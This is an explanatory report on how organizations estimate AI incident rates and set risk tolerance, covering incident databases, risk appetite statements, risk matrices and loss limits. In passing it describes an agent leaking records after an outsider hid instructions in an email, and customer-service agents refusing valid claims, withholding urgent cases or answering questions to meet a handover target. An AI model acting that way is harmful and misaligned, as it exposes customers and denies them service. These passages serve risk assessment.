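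The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Its editors do not decide whether each allegation is true. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot's dangerous behavior counts if a worker had to cut the power, but usually not if the robot detected its own fault and shut down. An organization therefore can't use the database to learn how often built-in safeguards activate.

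The number of entries in an incident database can differ greatly from the number of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the danger, three individual cases remained. In contrast, some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of harms each.

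Many more events never reach a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI contributed, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses at these six stages multiply. If 60% of cases passed each stage, fewer than 5% would pass all six, so it is not outlandish to assume that one event in 20 is recorded in a database.

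The events that do get recorded are mostly sudden, dramatic and obviously connected with AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that companies also have a reason to keep quiet about their failures, because a written record of the harms their AI has caused could become evidence against them in court. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies and governments would share their incidents, but after eight years most still don't.

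What directors read also depends on where they live and which outlets they prefer. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the harms in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. In the United States, they appeared in 26% of articles from outlets on the political right and 40% of those from center-right outlets. Harms from relying too much on AI, or from losing control of decisions to it, got the least attention overall, at about 9%, although they could arise in almost any office. The sample included only free online articles, so the exact percentages may not hold for the press as a whole.

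An organization's own records can fill some of these gaps. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends near-miss logs and audit data from the organizations that run the systems, since these can show how often a system fails and how much it is used.

### Rising counts and falling rates

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for 2025 had passed that for 2024 by October, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. The count depends on how much people use AI and how readily they report its failures, as well as on how often it causes harm per use, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI was becoming more dangerous. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of limits in data collection, so some of the later rise may be a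 recovery from that low.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in the rate of harm in conversations about self-harm. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%. Over the same two years, matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve.

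These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and their own simulation gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen. Even if the estimates are right, total harm grew, so the trend could reassure a company that limits harm per conversation but not one that limits harm per year.

Self-driving cars allow a better test of news-based counts, because companies testing them in California must report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these official reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the official count reached 22. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays of up to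 six months did not raise it much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the database apparently also included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. But it suggests that the number of incidents in the news in a given month is a poor guide to the number of collisions that month.

Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the drop was not statistically significant.

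Comparing one year with the next removes reporting bias only if the bias stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that it may change because public attention brings in more reports, while journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine.

### Probability models from news reports

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) tried to turn incident news directly into probabilities. They used a small language model to extract details from stories in the OECD monitor, such as the AI system, its purpose, what went wrong and who was at risk. They also assigned each case one of the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Their program then calculated how often these features occur together. For facial recognition, it gave a probability of 0.333 for "unacceptable" risk,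 the level for uses the Act bans, and the same probability for "minimal" risk.

These probabilities are shares of news items. A third of the relevant stories about facial recognition involved a use at the "unacceptable" level, but we can't infer from this how often facial recognition harms anyone, because people who unlock their phones without trouble don't make the news. If newspapers ran more stories about banned uses, the probability would rise even if the technology and its use stayed the same. Fumagalli and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and acknowledge that biased sources would distort it. The model could still help an organization list the ways a harm might come about, but it can't supply the rates at which harms occur.

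Abraham and colleagues used incident data to sort each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid growth to a risk under control. They corrected for reporting delays, exposure and media attention where they could. For self-driving cars, the phases from the AI Incident Database matched those from the official collision reports in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They concluded that experts have to interpret such data, and showed that someone who reads the individual reports can spot when companies expanded their fleets. But they read the reports themselves, after analysing the official record, so this is weak evidence that an independent panel would spot these expansions too.

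### When an incident reveals a new kind of failure

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the updating formula works only if the rate of events does not change, no common cause produces several events at once, and one event does not make another more likely. AI can violate all three conditions because developers update their models, many companies share the same model, and attackers copy methods that have worked.

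If a system has changed but still fails in familiar ways, the company can keep the formula and give its old evidence less weight. For example, dividing both a and b by ten treats ten leaks in 100 years as one leak in ten years. The estimate stays at 0.10 leaks per year, but the next leak will move it much more.

When an incident reveals a mechanism that the company's risk estimate didn't cover, the company should model it separately. Suppose the estimate covered agents that open the wrong record by mistake, and then another firm's agent leaks records because an outsider hid instructions in an email it read. The company's own years without an incident are weak evidence about such attacks, since perhaps nobody had tried one. It should estimate the rate of these attacks starting from a weak prior, then add the result to the rate of ordinary mistakes.

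Almost any incident seems new if people describe it in enough detail. It helps to ask the engineers whether the trouble-free years would have exposed this kind of weakness, and whether the estimate already allowed for it. If both answers are yes, the company can update its old estimate. Otherwise it needs to revise its account of how the harm happens.

Statistics can partly help with this. Kasperek notes that analysts commonly see a serious conflict between old and new data when the new result had less than a 5% chance given the old data. With a = 1 and b = 10, the chance of at least one leak in two years is 17%, so one leak is not a reason to doubt the model. Two leaks would be, because the chance of two or more is below 3%. But this test is based only on the number of leaks, so it would not flag a single leak by an unforeseen route.

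Some changes in the rate of incidents last. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of their data. The raw counts didn't surge until 2023. The popularity of software is a crude measure of its use, so the date is uncertain, but an average over the whole period from 2017 would clearly have understated the later danger. Incidents with self-driving cars, however, rose after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 and returned to their usual level within a year. An organization that has just read about an incident can't yet know whether it is part of a lasting increase or a temporary one.

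Deliberate attacks are especially hard to estimate from public data. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. They also say their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm. To find those, someone has to read the individual reports, and a detailed account of one attack can be more useful than many brief entries. The company's engineers can try the same attack on a test copy of their own agent to see whether it works.

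## Deciding who is asked, about which harms, and when

An organization that has revised its risk estimate still has to find out how much risk it is willing to accept. Before writing any questions, it has to decide whom to ask, about which harms, and when. If a company calls a meeting about data leaks the week after a leak, the incident has determined the date and the topic, and probably who attends.

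### What the standards ask for

Standards for enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organization's risks together, cover part of this preparation. In ISO 31000, its general risk management standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) tells organizations to specify how much risk of each type they may take in pursuit of their objectives. They should do this at the start of a risk assessment, considering their values, resources and obligations, as well as the views of stakeholders, including anyone who believes a decision affects them. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies such as boards are accountable for overseeing it. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2024.

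In their guidance for COSO, Rittenberg and Martens say that managers should develop the risk appetite and the board should review and agree to it. One method they recommend is a facilitated discussion in which managers and directors rank their objectives, talk through scenarios and revise a statement over several rounds. They describe a university whose managers placed possible losses along a line from acceptable to unacceptable. The managers put extra costs from incompatible computers near the acceptable end and damage to the university's research reputation at the unacceptable end.

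NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risks. It also recommends that organizations collect feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. The recommendation for a diverse team may be dropped, because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

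ISO and NIST let each organization decide how to ask people about its risk tolerance. ISO tells organizations to consider the biases and beliefs of the people who identify risks, but it doesn't explain how to correct for them.

### From a board's statement to limits and indicators

Banking has a procedure for turning a general statement of risk appetite into working limits. According to the Financial Stability Board, a bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer should help draft the statement, and the board should approve it. The three executives then translate it into limits for each part of the business, and an auditor or other independent party checks the whole arrangement. Boultwood describes a similar sequence, in which an organization lists its main categories of risk, writes a short qualitative statement for each, and attaches *key risk indicators*, measurements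 that warn of growing risk.

The company in the earlier example, whose AI agent answers customers and might leak their records, could easily write a statement like this:

> We have a low appetite for privacy risk, and we accept moderate risk from AI where it significantly improves our service.

This is a weak statement, because it fits a 2% yearly chance of a leak as well as a 10% chance, and no one could use it to object to either. A usable one would be longer:

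> The agent may answer customers unsupervised only while the estimated annual chance that it shows one customer's records to another, with safeguards in place, is at most 5%. The security team updates the estimate every quarter. If it passes 3%, the head of customer service informs the board. If it passes 5%, employees check every reply until it falls back to 5% or below. We assume that each leak would expose one customer's records.

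The last sentence follows the Financial Stability Board's advice to record the assumptions behind a bank's plans in its appetite statement. If engineers later discover that a single mistake could expose thousands of customers, the company will know that its limit doesn't cover that case. It can then set a new limit even if nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

If each department is allowed the whole company's risk limit, the company can exceed it. If three departments each run an agent with a 5% yearly chance of a leak, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each department would need a limit of about 1.7%. If the agents share a model, their leaks are more likely to coincide. That lowers the chance of at least one leak below 14%, but one flaw could then expose customers of all three departments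 at once. ISO asks organizations to decide in advance how they will account for combinations of risks like these.

Leaks should be rare, so the security team can't count them to tell whether the agent is within its limit. It needs an indicator based on something more frequent, such as how often the agent tries to open a record that doesn't belong to the customer it is talking to. A badly chosen indicator can make things worse. In ISACA's example of a travel company's chatbot, one indicator is the share of conversations passed to human staff, with a target below 10%. The easiest way to meet that target is to have the chatbot answer questions it should have passed on, and some of those answers will be wrong.

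### The objection that risk appetite is too vague

Norman Marks, who writes about risk management, calls risk appetite a "flawed concept" and notes that risk experts disparage it. Rittenberg and Martens write that some managers think they already express their risk appetite in the normal course of business, while others point out that risk management did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

Some of Rittenberg and Martens' examples support the critics. Their list of tolerances for an aerospace supplier consists mostly of phrases such as "low", "very low" and "near zero". An inspector could not use "near zero risk tolerance for product defects" to decide which batch to reject. Another item, read literally, means that the supplier has a low tolerance for meeting customers' orders on time.

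Rittenberg and Martens reply that an organization that skips the discussion is assuming everyone will understand vague comments. They describe a company where one division ignored a policy, and lost money, because it did not know that the policy guarded against a significant risk. This is a good argument for explaining the reasons behind limits. They also list recent disasters, including the financial crisis and the Icelandic volcanic eruption that stopped air travel in 2010, and conclude that a clearly communicated risk appetite could have saved a lot of money. This argument is weaker because they don't show that companies with written statements did any better. A list of recent disasters may also persuade a board for the wrong reasons.

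The objection is sound against broad statements, which can't settle whether to go ahead with a particular use. It is much weaker against the tolerances that an organization derives from them. For example, the university that had a "moderate" appetite for risks to its teaching turned this into a rule that students' ratings of their teachers should not fall by more than 5%. A broad statement can still help an organization decide which harms deserve the strictest limits. Marks also accepts that many companies have to produce such a statement and should find a way to meet the requirement.

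### Whose tolerance counts

The board is the natural choice to ask about losses that fall on the organization, since it has the authority to accept them and can find out what the organization could survive. Executives know the business better, but their pay may depend on the product going ahead. The staff who work alongside an AI system often know best how it goes wrong and what happens to customers when it does, but they may fear that it will replace them, which could make them less tolerant of its mistakes than of their own.

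Harm to outsiders is more difficult because the board is accepting a risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. In comments on a 2022 draft of the NIST framework, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked NIST to address the competing incentives of profit-seeking organizations and of unequal societies whose members differ in their tolerance of risk.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set limits for highly capable general-purpose AI. They invited 379 people, most from an OECD expert network, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

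| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Allowing AI companies to set thresholds on their own got the lowest rating of any statement in the survey. Participants worried that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54) and that companies might downplay risks to stay within their limits (1.44). Private-sector participants gave some answers that suited AI companies. They only mildly favored requiring a company to notify an independent public body when its system exceeds a capability threshold (0.50), while other participants strongly favored it (1.33). They may have been protecting their employers or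 known more about the practical difficulties.

Participants agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42), but they were much less sure what counts as one. For risk thresholds, they gave mild support to expert opinion (0.63), limits used in other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). An organization therefore can't rely on an agreed method and has to write down its own reasons for choosing 5% over 1%.

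Only 116 people completed the survey, and just over a fifth of them worked in the private sector. Participants rated each statement separately, so they could support both broad participation and strict verification without considering the drawbacks of either. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied thresholds are desirable and that participants may have understood the terms differently. Participants were also thinking about public policy for the most advanced systems, not a travel company's chatbot. The results are good evidence that experts distrusted limits that AI companies set for themselves, but they don't show that panels would set better ones.

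Some participants warned that members of the public, including the people most affected, may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. This objection applies more to letting them estimate risks than to asking what they would tolerate. A customer doesn't need to understand language models to explain how it would affect her if a stranger learned her address.

One reasonable arrangement is for the board to make the decision, but to ask a group of customers the same questions first and record their answers separately. If the customers would accept a 1% yearly chance of a leak and the board would accept 5%, the board doesn't have to adopt the lower figure, since customers may give little weight to savings that go to the company. But it should have to explain the difference. If someone averaged the two figures to 3%, the board could avoid explaining it.

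The company should choose which customers to consult by a rule unrelated to recent news, such as a random draw from its customer list. Someone who suffered in a recent leak can help the board understand how bad the harm is, but that person's experience is only one case, and the company would probably not have thought of inviting them without the news coverage.

### Keeping the estimate apart from the tolerance

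When the same people estimate a risk and decide how much of it to accept, they can get the result they want by adjusting whichever number is easier to argue about. A manager keen to launch the agent can bring it within its limit by lowering the estimate from 6% to 4% or raising the limit from 5% to 7%. NIST recommends that independent assessors, or internal experts other than the system's front-line developers, take part in assessing it. The same reasoning supports keeping the assessors out of the decision about tolerance.

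The order of setting a tolerance and estimating the risk also matters. A board that has just heard an estimate of 4% may settle on a limit of 5% because that limit lets the project continue, or because the estimate has anchored its answer. A board can avoid this problem by literally following ISO's advice to set criteria at the start of the assessment. In a small firm where one person has to do both, that person can still write down and date the tolerance before working out the estimate.

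However, a board that doesn't know what is achievable may choose an impossible limit. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort uses up scarce resources. Human staff leak records too, so a limit of 0.01% for any leak would require shutting down the call centre as well as the agent. The company can record the board's first answer, then show it the estimates for the agent and the staff and let it revise the limit. The company should keep both answers on file with the reason for any change, so that a later reader can see whether the estimates influenced the limit.

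This separation also helps after an incident. The people who make the estimate should study the incident closely, because it may reveal a weakness in their own system. The people who set the tolerance need to know much less, mainly whether the incident showed that the harm is worse for victims than they had realized.

### Listing harms before looking at incidents

If a board begins with a recent leak, it will probably set a limit for leaks and may stop there. ISO tells organizations to identify risks from their objectives, and NIST asks them to define the tasks that the AI system will support. Combining the two gives a list of harms that doesn't depend on the news. For the customer-service agent, part of the list might look like this:

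| What the agent can do | What the company wants | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open customer records | Personal details stay private | A customer sees someone else's records |
| Approve refunds | Customers get what the company owes them | The agent refuses valid claims |
| Explain contract terms | Customers can rely on the advice | A customer misses a deadline and loses a right |
| Pass urgent cases to staff | People in difficulty get help quickly | The agent keeps an urgent case to itself |

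Only the first harm is likely to make the news. The others are harder to notice, and a customer who misses a deadline may never learn that the agent caused it.

Once the list is complete, the organization should compare it with incident reports, because people tend to list the failures they can already imagine. A company that has never heard of attackers hiding instructions in emails, for example, may not think of that possibility. If an incident doesn't fit any row of the table, the organization should add a row and describe the new harm as briefly and plainly as the others. A longer, more vivid description would bring back the imbalance.

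Participants in Schuett and colleagues' study agreed that different harms need different risk thresholds (1.22). But a separate limit for every harm would take a lot of work to monitor, and the Financial Stability Board advises banks to weigh thoroughness against that work. The company might set numerical limits only for the harms that would hurt people most or are hardest to reverse, and use simpler rules for the rest.

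### Benefits and the cost of restriction

After an incident, the harm is easy to picture, but the drawbacks of preventing it are not. Journalists don't report on customers who waited an extra hour because a company had restricted its AI agent. NIST asks organizations to document a system's expected benefits as well as the financial and other losses from its errors. ISO notes that measures to reduce a risk can create new ones.

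It helps to describe these costs in familiar units. If the agent handles 200,000 conversations a year and an employee needs two minutes to check each one, checking takes about 6,700 hours, the work of roughly four full-time employees. The company has to hire them, move them from other work or make customers wait. Rittenberg and Martens give the example of a health service that makes such a choice openly. It aims to treat all emergency patients within two hours, but accepts that 5% of the time people whose lives are not in danger may wait up to four, because treating everyone faster would cost too much.

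The AI system should be compared with whatever would replace it, which may be overworked staff, older software or no service at all. NIST calls this the human baseline and admits that it is difficult to establish, because people and AI systems perform tasks differently. The comparison can also count against AI. The ACLU wanted the framework to include more on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all and on alternatives that don't use AI. If a board can choose only between a supervised agent and an unsupervised one, it can't say that it wants neither.

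For severe or irreversible harms, the board can still state its tolerance before it sees the benefits, just as it does before it sees the estimate. For ordinary errors, it can reasonably consider harms and benefits together.

### Choosing the date

If an organization reviews its tolerance only after something goes wrong, it will always be asking people who have just heard bad news. ISO and NIST both tell organizations to plan periodic reviews, and NIST asks them to set their frequency. In one of Rittenberg and Martens' examples, a financial company reviews its appetite every year, and its board also reviews it whenever the economic outlook changes significantly.

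Yearly reviews may be too infrequent for AI, so some extra reviews are necessary. COSO's *Risk Appetite*, the newer 2020 guidance, stresses that an appetite must adapt to changing conditions. NIST's companion Playbook, reproduced on myctrl.tools, advises organizations to recognize that tolerance may change over the life of an AI system. The company can list in advance the events that will prompt an extra review, such as a new law or a decision to let the agent approve larger refunds, so that no one can call a review just because the current mood favors a stricter or looser limit.

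A date fixed by the calendar may still fall just after an incident. If incidents that alarm the board occur at random about four times a year, and each affects its judgment for a month, any given meeting has a 28% chance of being affected. With one such incident a month, the chance is 63%. If the effect lasts nearly two years, as the extra cash did after hurricanes, almost every meeting will be affected.

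Postponing the meeting is therefore unreliable, and it lets whoever controls the calendar influence the result. It seems better to hold the meeting as planned, record the incident, and keep the existing limit while the new answer is provisional. The company asks the same questions again after a fixed interval, perhaps three months, and changes the limit only if the new answer has lasted. With four incidents a year, the chance that both meetings fall within a month after an incident is only about 8%. The company can act sooner if someone gives a concrete reason, such as a new law or a large loss. No study has established the best interval, so three months is a guess.

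Waiting leaves the limit too high in the meantime if the board has understood something important about the harm and is right to want a lower one. For severe or irreversible harms, the company could apply the stricter of the two limits until the second meeting. It should decide on this rule, and on what counts as an incident, before one happens, because afterwards people who want a ban will argue that the incident is too important for the company to wait, and people who oppose a ban will call it irrelevant.

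An organization that has never set a tolerance should hold its first session soon, without waiting for an incident, so that it has an earlier answer for comparison when one occurs. The list of harms helps even if no incident has happened recently, because it gives participants the same descriptions whatever is in the news.

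## Choosing the form of the question

The answers an organization gets depend on whom it asks, which harms it asks about and how it asks. It could ask its directors for a word, a number or a choice between two options. Economists and psychologists have compared such methods for decades, mostly on individuals, and the methods often give different results.

### Same people, different answers

Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared how 1,507 young adults behaved in six common tests of risk-taking, such as choosing between lotteries. People who took large risks in one test were often cautious in another. The researchers called this disagreement between tests the "risk elicitation puzzle". Differences in strategy didn't explain it well. According to a summary from the University of Basel, people approached the tests in very different ways, but not systematically.

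The same people also rated their own willingness to take risks and reported how often they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, calculated how well these measures agreed about who took more risk. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum for two measures of the same thing. The behavioral tests had an average correlation of 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the self-ratings. The self-ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.20 with one another and 0.13 with reported activities. Frey and colleagues also found that a general willingness to take risks underlay the self-ratings and reported activities. This willingness was stable when 109 of the participants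 came back six months later.

A much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. It combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people and found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures. The behavioral tests were much less reliable than self-ratings, but reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, so the measures probably capture different things.

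Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, examined whether people notice that their answers conflict. They gave 198 students four tests with real money at stake. On average, a single attitude to risk could explain both choices in 2.8 of the six possible pairs of tests, compared with 1.3 if the students had chosen at random. Right after each test, the students rated how risky their choice had been. On average, they gave higher ratings in the tests where they had taken more risk.

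Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that the students varied their risks deliberately, so we can't simply call them inconsistent. Their study is good evidence against carelessness, especially since students who were better with numbers were no more consistent. But if a director knowingly gives a bold answer to one question and a cautious answer to another, the company still doesn't know which to use as its limit.

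*Procedural invariance* is the assumption that equivalent questions yield the same preference. Researchers can't test it on its own, because if two questions get different answers, the person's preference may have changed between them. An organization that uses only one format relies on this assumption without checking it.

These results may not carry over to boards. The correlations show whether two methods rank people in the same order, but a company needs to know how much risk it will accept. The participants were mostly young, gambled small sums for themselves and did not discuss their answers, whereas a board can discuss conflicting answers. Averaging the directors' answers won't stop the result from depending on the method, though, because the average caution of Holzmeister and Stefan's students also differed from test to test.

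### Words such as "low appetite"

The simplest format is a verbal scale:

> How much appetite does the company have for the risk that its AI agent shows one customer's records to another: none, low, moderate or high?

Directors can answer a question that uses words like "low" in seconds, without knowing any statistics. But their answers are comparable only if they all mean the same thing by "low", and they probably don't. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people understood such terms very differently even with guidelines on their meaning. A glossary that defines "low" as below 2% may therefore not be enough. If the directors can work with 2%, the company might as well ask them for a percentage.

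Verbal scales are more useful for comparing harms than for setting a limit on one. Directors who can't put a number on their tolerance for leaks or late replies may still agree that they have less appetite for leaks. The relative success of self-ratings in psychology is little reason to set limits in words, because those ratings are good at showing that one person is bolder than another. A director can be cautious all her life and still not know whether a 2% chance of a leak is too high.

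### Likelihood-impact matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each box has a color or a label such as "medium", which indicates how urgently the organization should act. People usually meet it as a pair of questions:

> How likely is the agent to show one customer's records to another, from 1 (rare) to 5 (frequent)? How severe would the harm be, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic)?

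Both questions ask for a risk estimate. The colors of a risk matrix express the tolerance, and *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that someone has to choose those colors before placing any risks in the grid. If a company copied its matrix from a template, its directors may never have stated a tolerance. To find out what risks they would accept, the company could ask them to color an empty grid.

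Even then, the matrix would have serious flaws. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, makes four criticisms:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks end up in the same box.
- It can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.
- Its categories are a poor basis for dividing money between safeguards.
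- People have to interpret the categories, and two people may rate the same risks in opposite ways.

A matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose it has two levels each for likelihood and severity, with the boundaries at a 10% yearly chance and a $1 million loss. Suppose also that the agent has a 9% chance each year of granting mistaken refunds worth $900,000. Both figures are below the boundaries, so the matrix rates this risk "low". The agent also has a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1.1 million, which the matrix rates "medium" because the loss is just over $1 million. The expected loss is $81,000 a year from the refunds and $11,000 from the leak. A fear of large losses can't justify rating the leak higher, since the two losses are similar in size.

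According to Cox, a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many situations where people use matrices, because organizations work hardest to prevent severe harms.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example of two fuel leaks rated with a matrix from an American military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the weekly leak higher, although the smaller one adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Ten pounds at once may do more damage per pound than a steady drip, which makes the example less convincing.

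Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's criticisms on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. However, the matrix rated none of the real infections in the wrong order, and they had to add invented cases to produce such an error. They recommend keeping matrices as an aid to discussion but not letting them determine decisions. That seems right for a first sorting of harms, but a category that covers a thousandfold range can't serve as a limit.

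The design of the scale also affects the answers. According to Eight to Late, Hubbard found that 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4, so a small change in a score can move a risk past many others. Krisper suggests adding a more extreme level to a scale, since people tend to avoid the ends. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*) found that matrices did not always help people understand risks better than plain text did. They also found that when the levels of likelihood or impact rose in unequal steps, labels that reflected this made the matrix easier to understand.

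*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing intuitive scores with 64 factors that people can check, such as whether anyone has tested a system for bias. This could improve the estimates that go into a risk matrix, but facts about a system won't show how much risk its owners are willing to accept.

### Ratings of a described scenario

An organization can also describe a harm and ask people how acceptable the risk of it would be:

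> A customer asks the agent about a late parcel, and it shows her another customer's name, address and recent orders. She reports it the same day. Suppose this has a 2% chance of happening each year. How acceptable would it be to use the agent, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)?

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, used written scenarios to ask 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes. They argue that general ratings of how risky an application seems don't show what people are worried about. Someone who rates an AI judge as very risky may be thinking of wrongful convictions, discrimination or a lack of empathy, each of which calls for a different safeguard. The study therefore also asked people which risks and benefits they expected and how they weighed them.

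A scenario helps directors understand what they are accepting, and people without technical knowledge can answer it. But the company has to assume that one story represents a whole class of harms. If the customer in the story is hiding from a violent former partner, directors may judge all leaks by the worst one. A frightening scenario might also make them more cautious in general, as the horror film did with students in the experiment described earlier.

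A single rating doesn't provide a limit either, because nobody knows whether a 4 out of 7 means yes or no. The company can repeat the description with chances of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and ask directors each time whether the company should use the agent. The chance at which a director switches from yes to no is roughly that director's tolerance.

### Loss limits

A loss limit asks for the highest acceptable chance of losing more than a given amount:

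> What is the highest yearly chance you would accept that leaks by the agent cost the company more than $1 million?

*A conversation about risk should start with a question about tolerance* (2021), by the insurance broker WTW, gives the example of a company that accepts a 2% chance of losing more than $100 million. WTW suggests first working out how such a loss would affect earnings per share and whether it would breach the terms of the company's loans. This ties the tolerance to the company's risk capacity.

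One limit isn't enough, because a loss of "more than $1 million" could be $1.1 million or $100 million. In work on cybersecurity, Hubbard and Seiersen recommend drawing a curve of acceptable chances for losses of different sizes. Krisper describes how analysts estimate a plausible range for each input, simulate many possible years, and plot how often losses exceed each amount. The organization can compare this *loss exceedance curve* with the curve it would accept. The table shows three points on each curve, with invented figures.

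| Yearly loss of more than | Highest acceptable chance | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20% | 12% |
| $1 million | 5% | 7% |
| $10 million | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The agent exceeds the limit only for losses of more than $1 million. The company might respond by restricting how many records the agent can open in an hour, to make medium-sized leaks less likely.

Loss limits record the estimate and the tolerance separately, so anyone can see which one has changed. Their main weakness is that few people have an intuition for small probabilities, and the period a probability covers affects how people judge it. WTW suggests thinking about a chief executive's average tenure, which it puts at five years. A 2% chance each year is about a 10% chance over five years, and a director who accepts the first figure may object to the second, so the company should show both.

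Money is also a poor measure of harm to other people. Leaks from a small clinic might cost little in fines but ruin its patients' privacy. Whoever writes the question can instead define the limit by the number of people affected, for example by asking for the highest acceptable chance that the agent exposes more than 100 customers' records in a year.

### Choices between gambles

Decision analysts often infer a company's attitude to risk from its choices between gambles:

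> Suppose an AI product has an even chance of earning the company $10 million or losing it $5 million. Would you launch it?

If the directors say yes, the analyst keeps doubling both amounts until they say no. The largest gamble they accept gives an estimate of R, an amount of money that measures how willing the company is to take financial risks. Decision analysts call R the "risk tolerance", but it describes a general attitude, not a limit on a particular harm.

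The method relies on a *utility function*, u(x), which describes how much the company values gaining or losing x dollars. A cautious company values each extra dollar less than the one before. Its slope, u′(x), is then positive but falling, and the rate of change of the slope, u″(x), is negative. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, gives the standard definition of risk tolerance at x as −u′(x)/u″(x). Suppose this is the same number, R, however rich the company is. Then:

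1. u″(x)/u′(x) = −1/R. The left side is the rate of change of ln u′(x), so ln u′(x) = −x/R + a constant.
2. Therefore u′(x) = k · exp(−x/R), for some positive number k.
3. Therefore u(x) = m − kR · exp(−x/R), for some number m.

Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which option has the higher expected utility. We can therefore set m to 0 and kR to 1, which gives:

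u(x) = −exp(−x/R)

If the company is indifferent between doing nothing, which has a utility of −1, and an even gamble to win g or lose g/2, then ½ exp(−g/R) + ½ exp(g/2R) = 1. The solution is g ≈ 0.96R, so the largest g the company would accept is within 4% of R. Analysts therefore estimate R by asking for the largest amount at which people would still accept an even gamble to win that amount or lose half of it.

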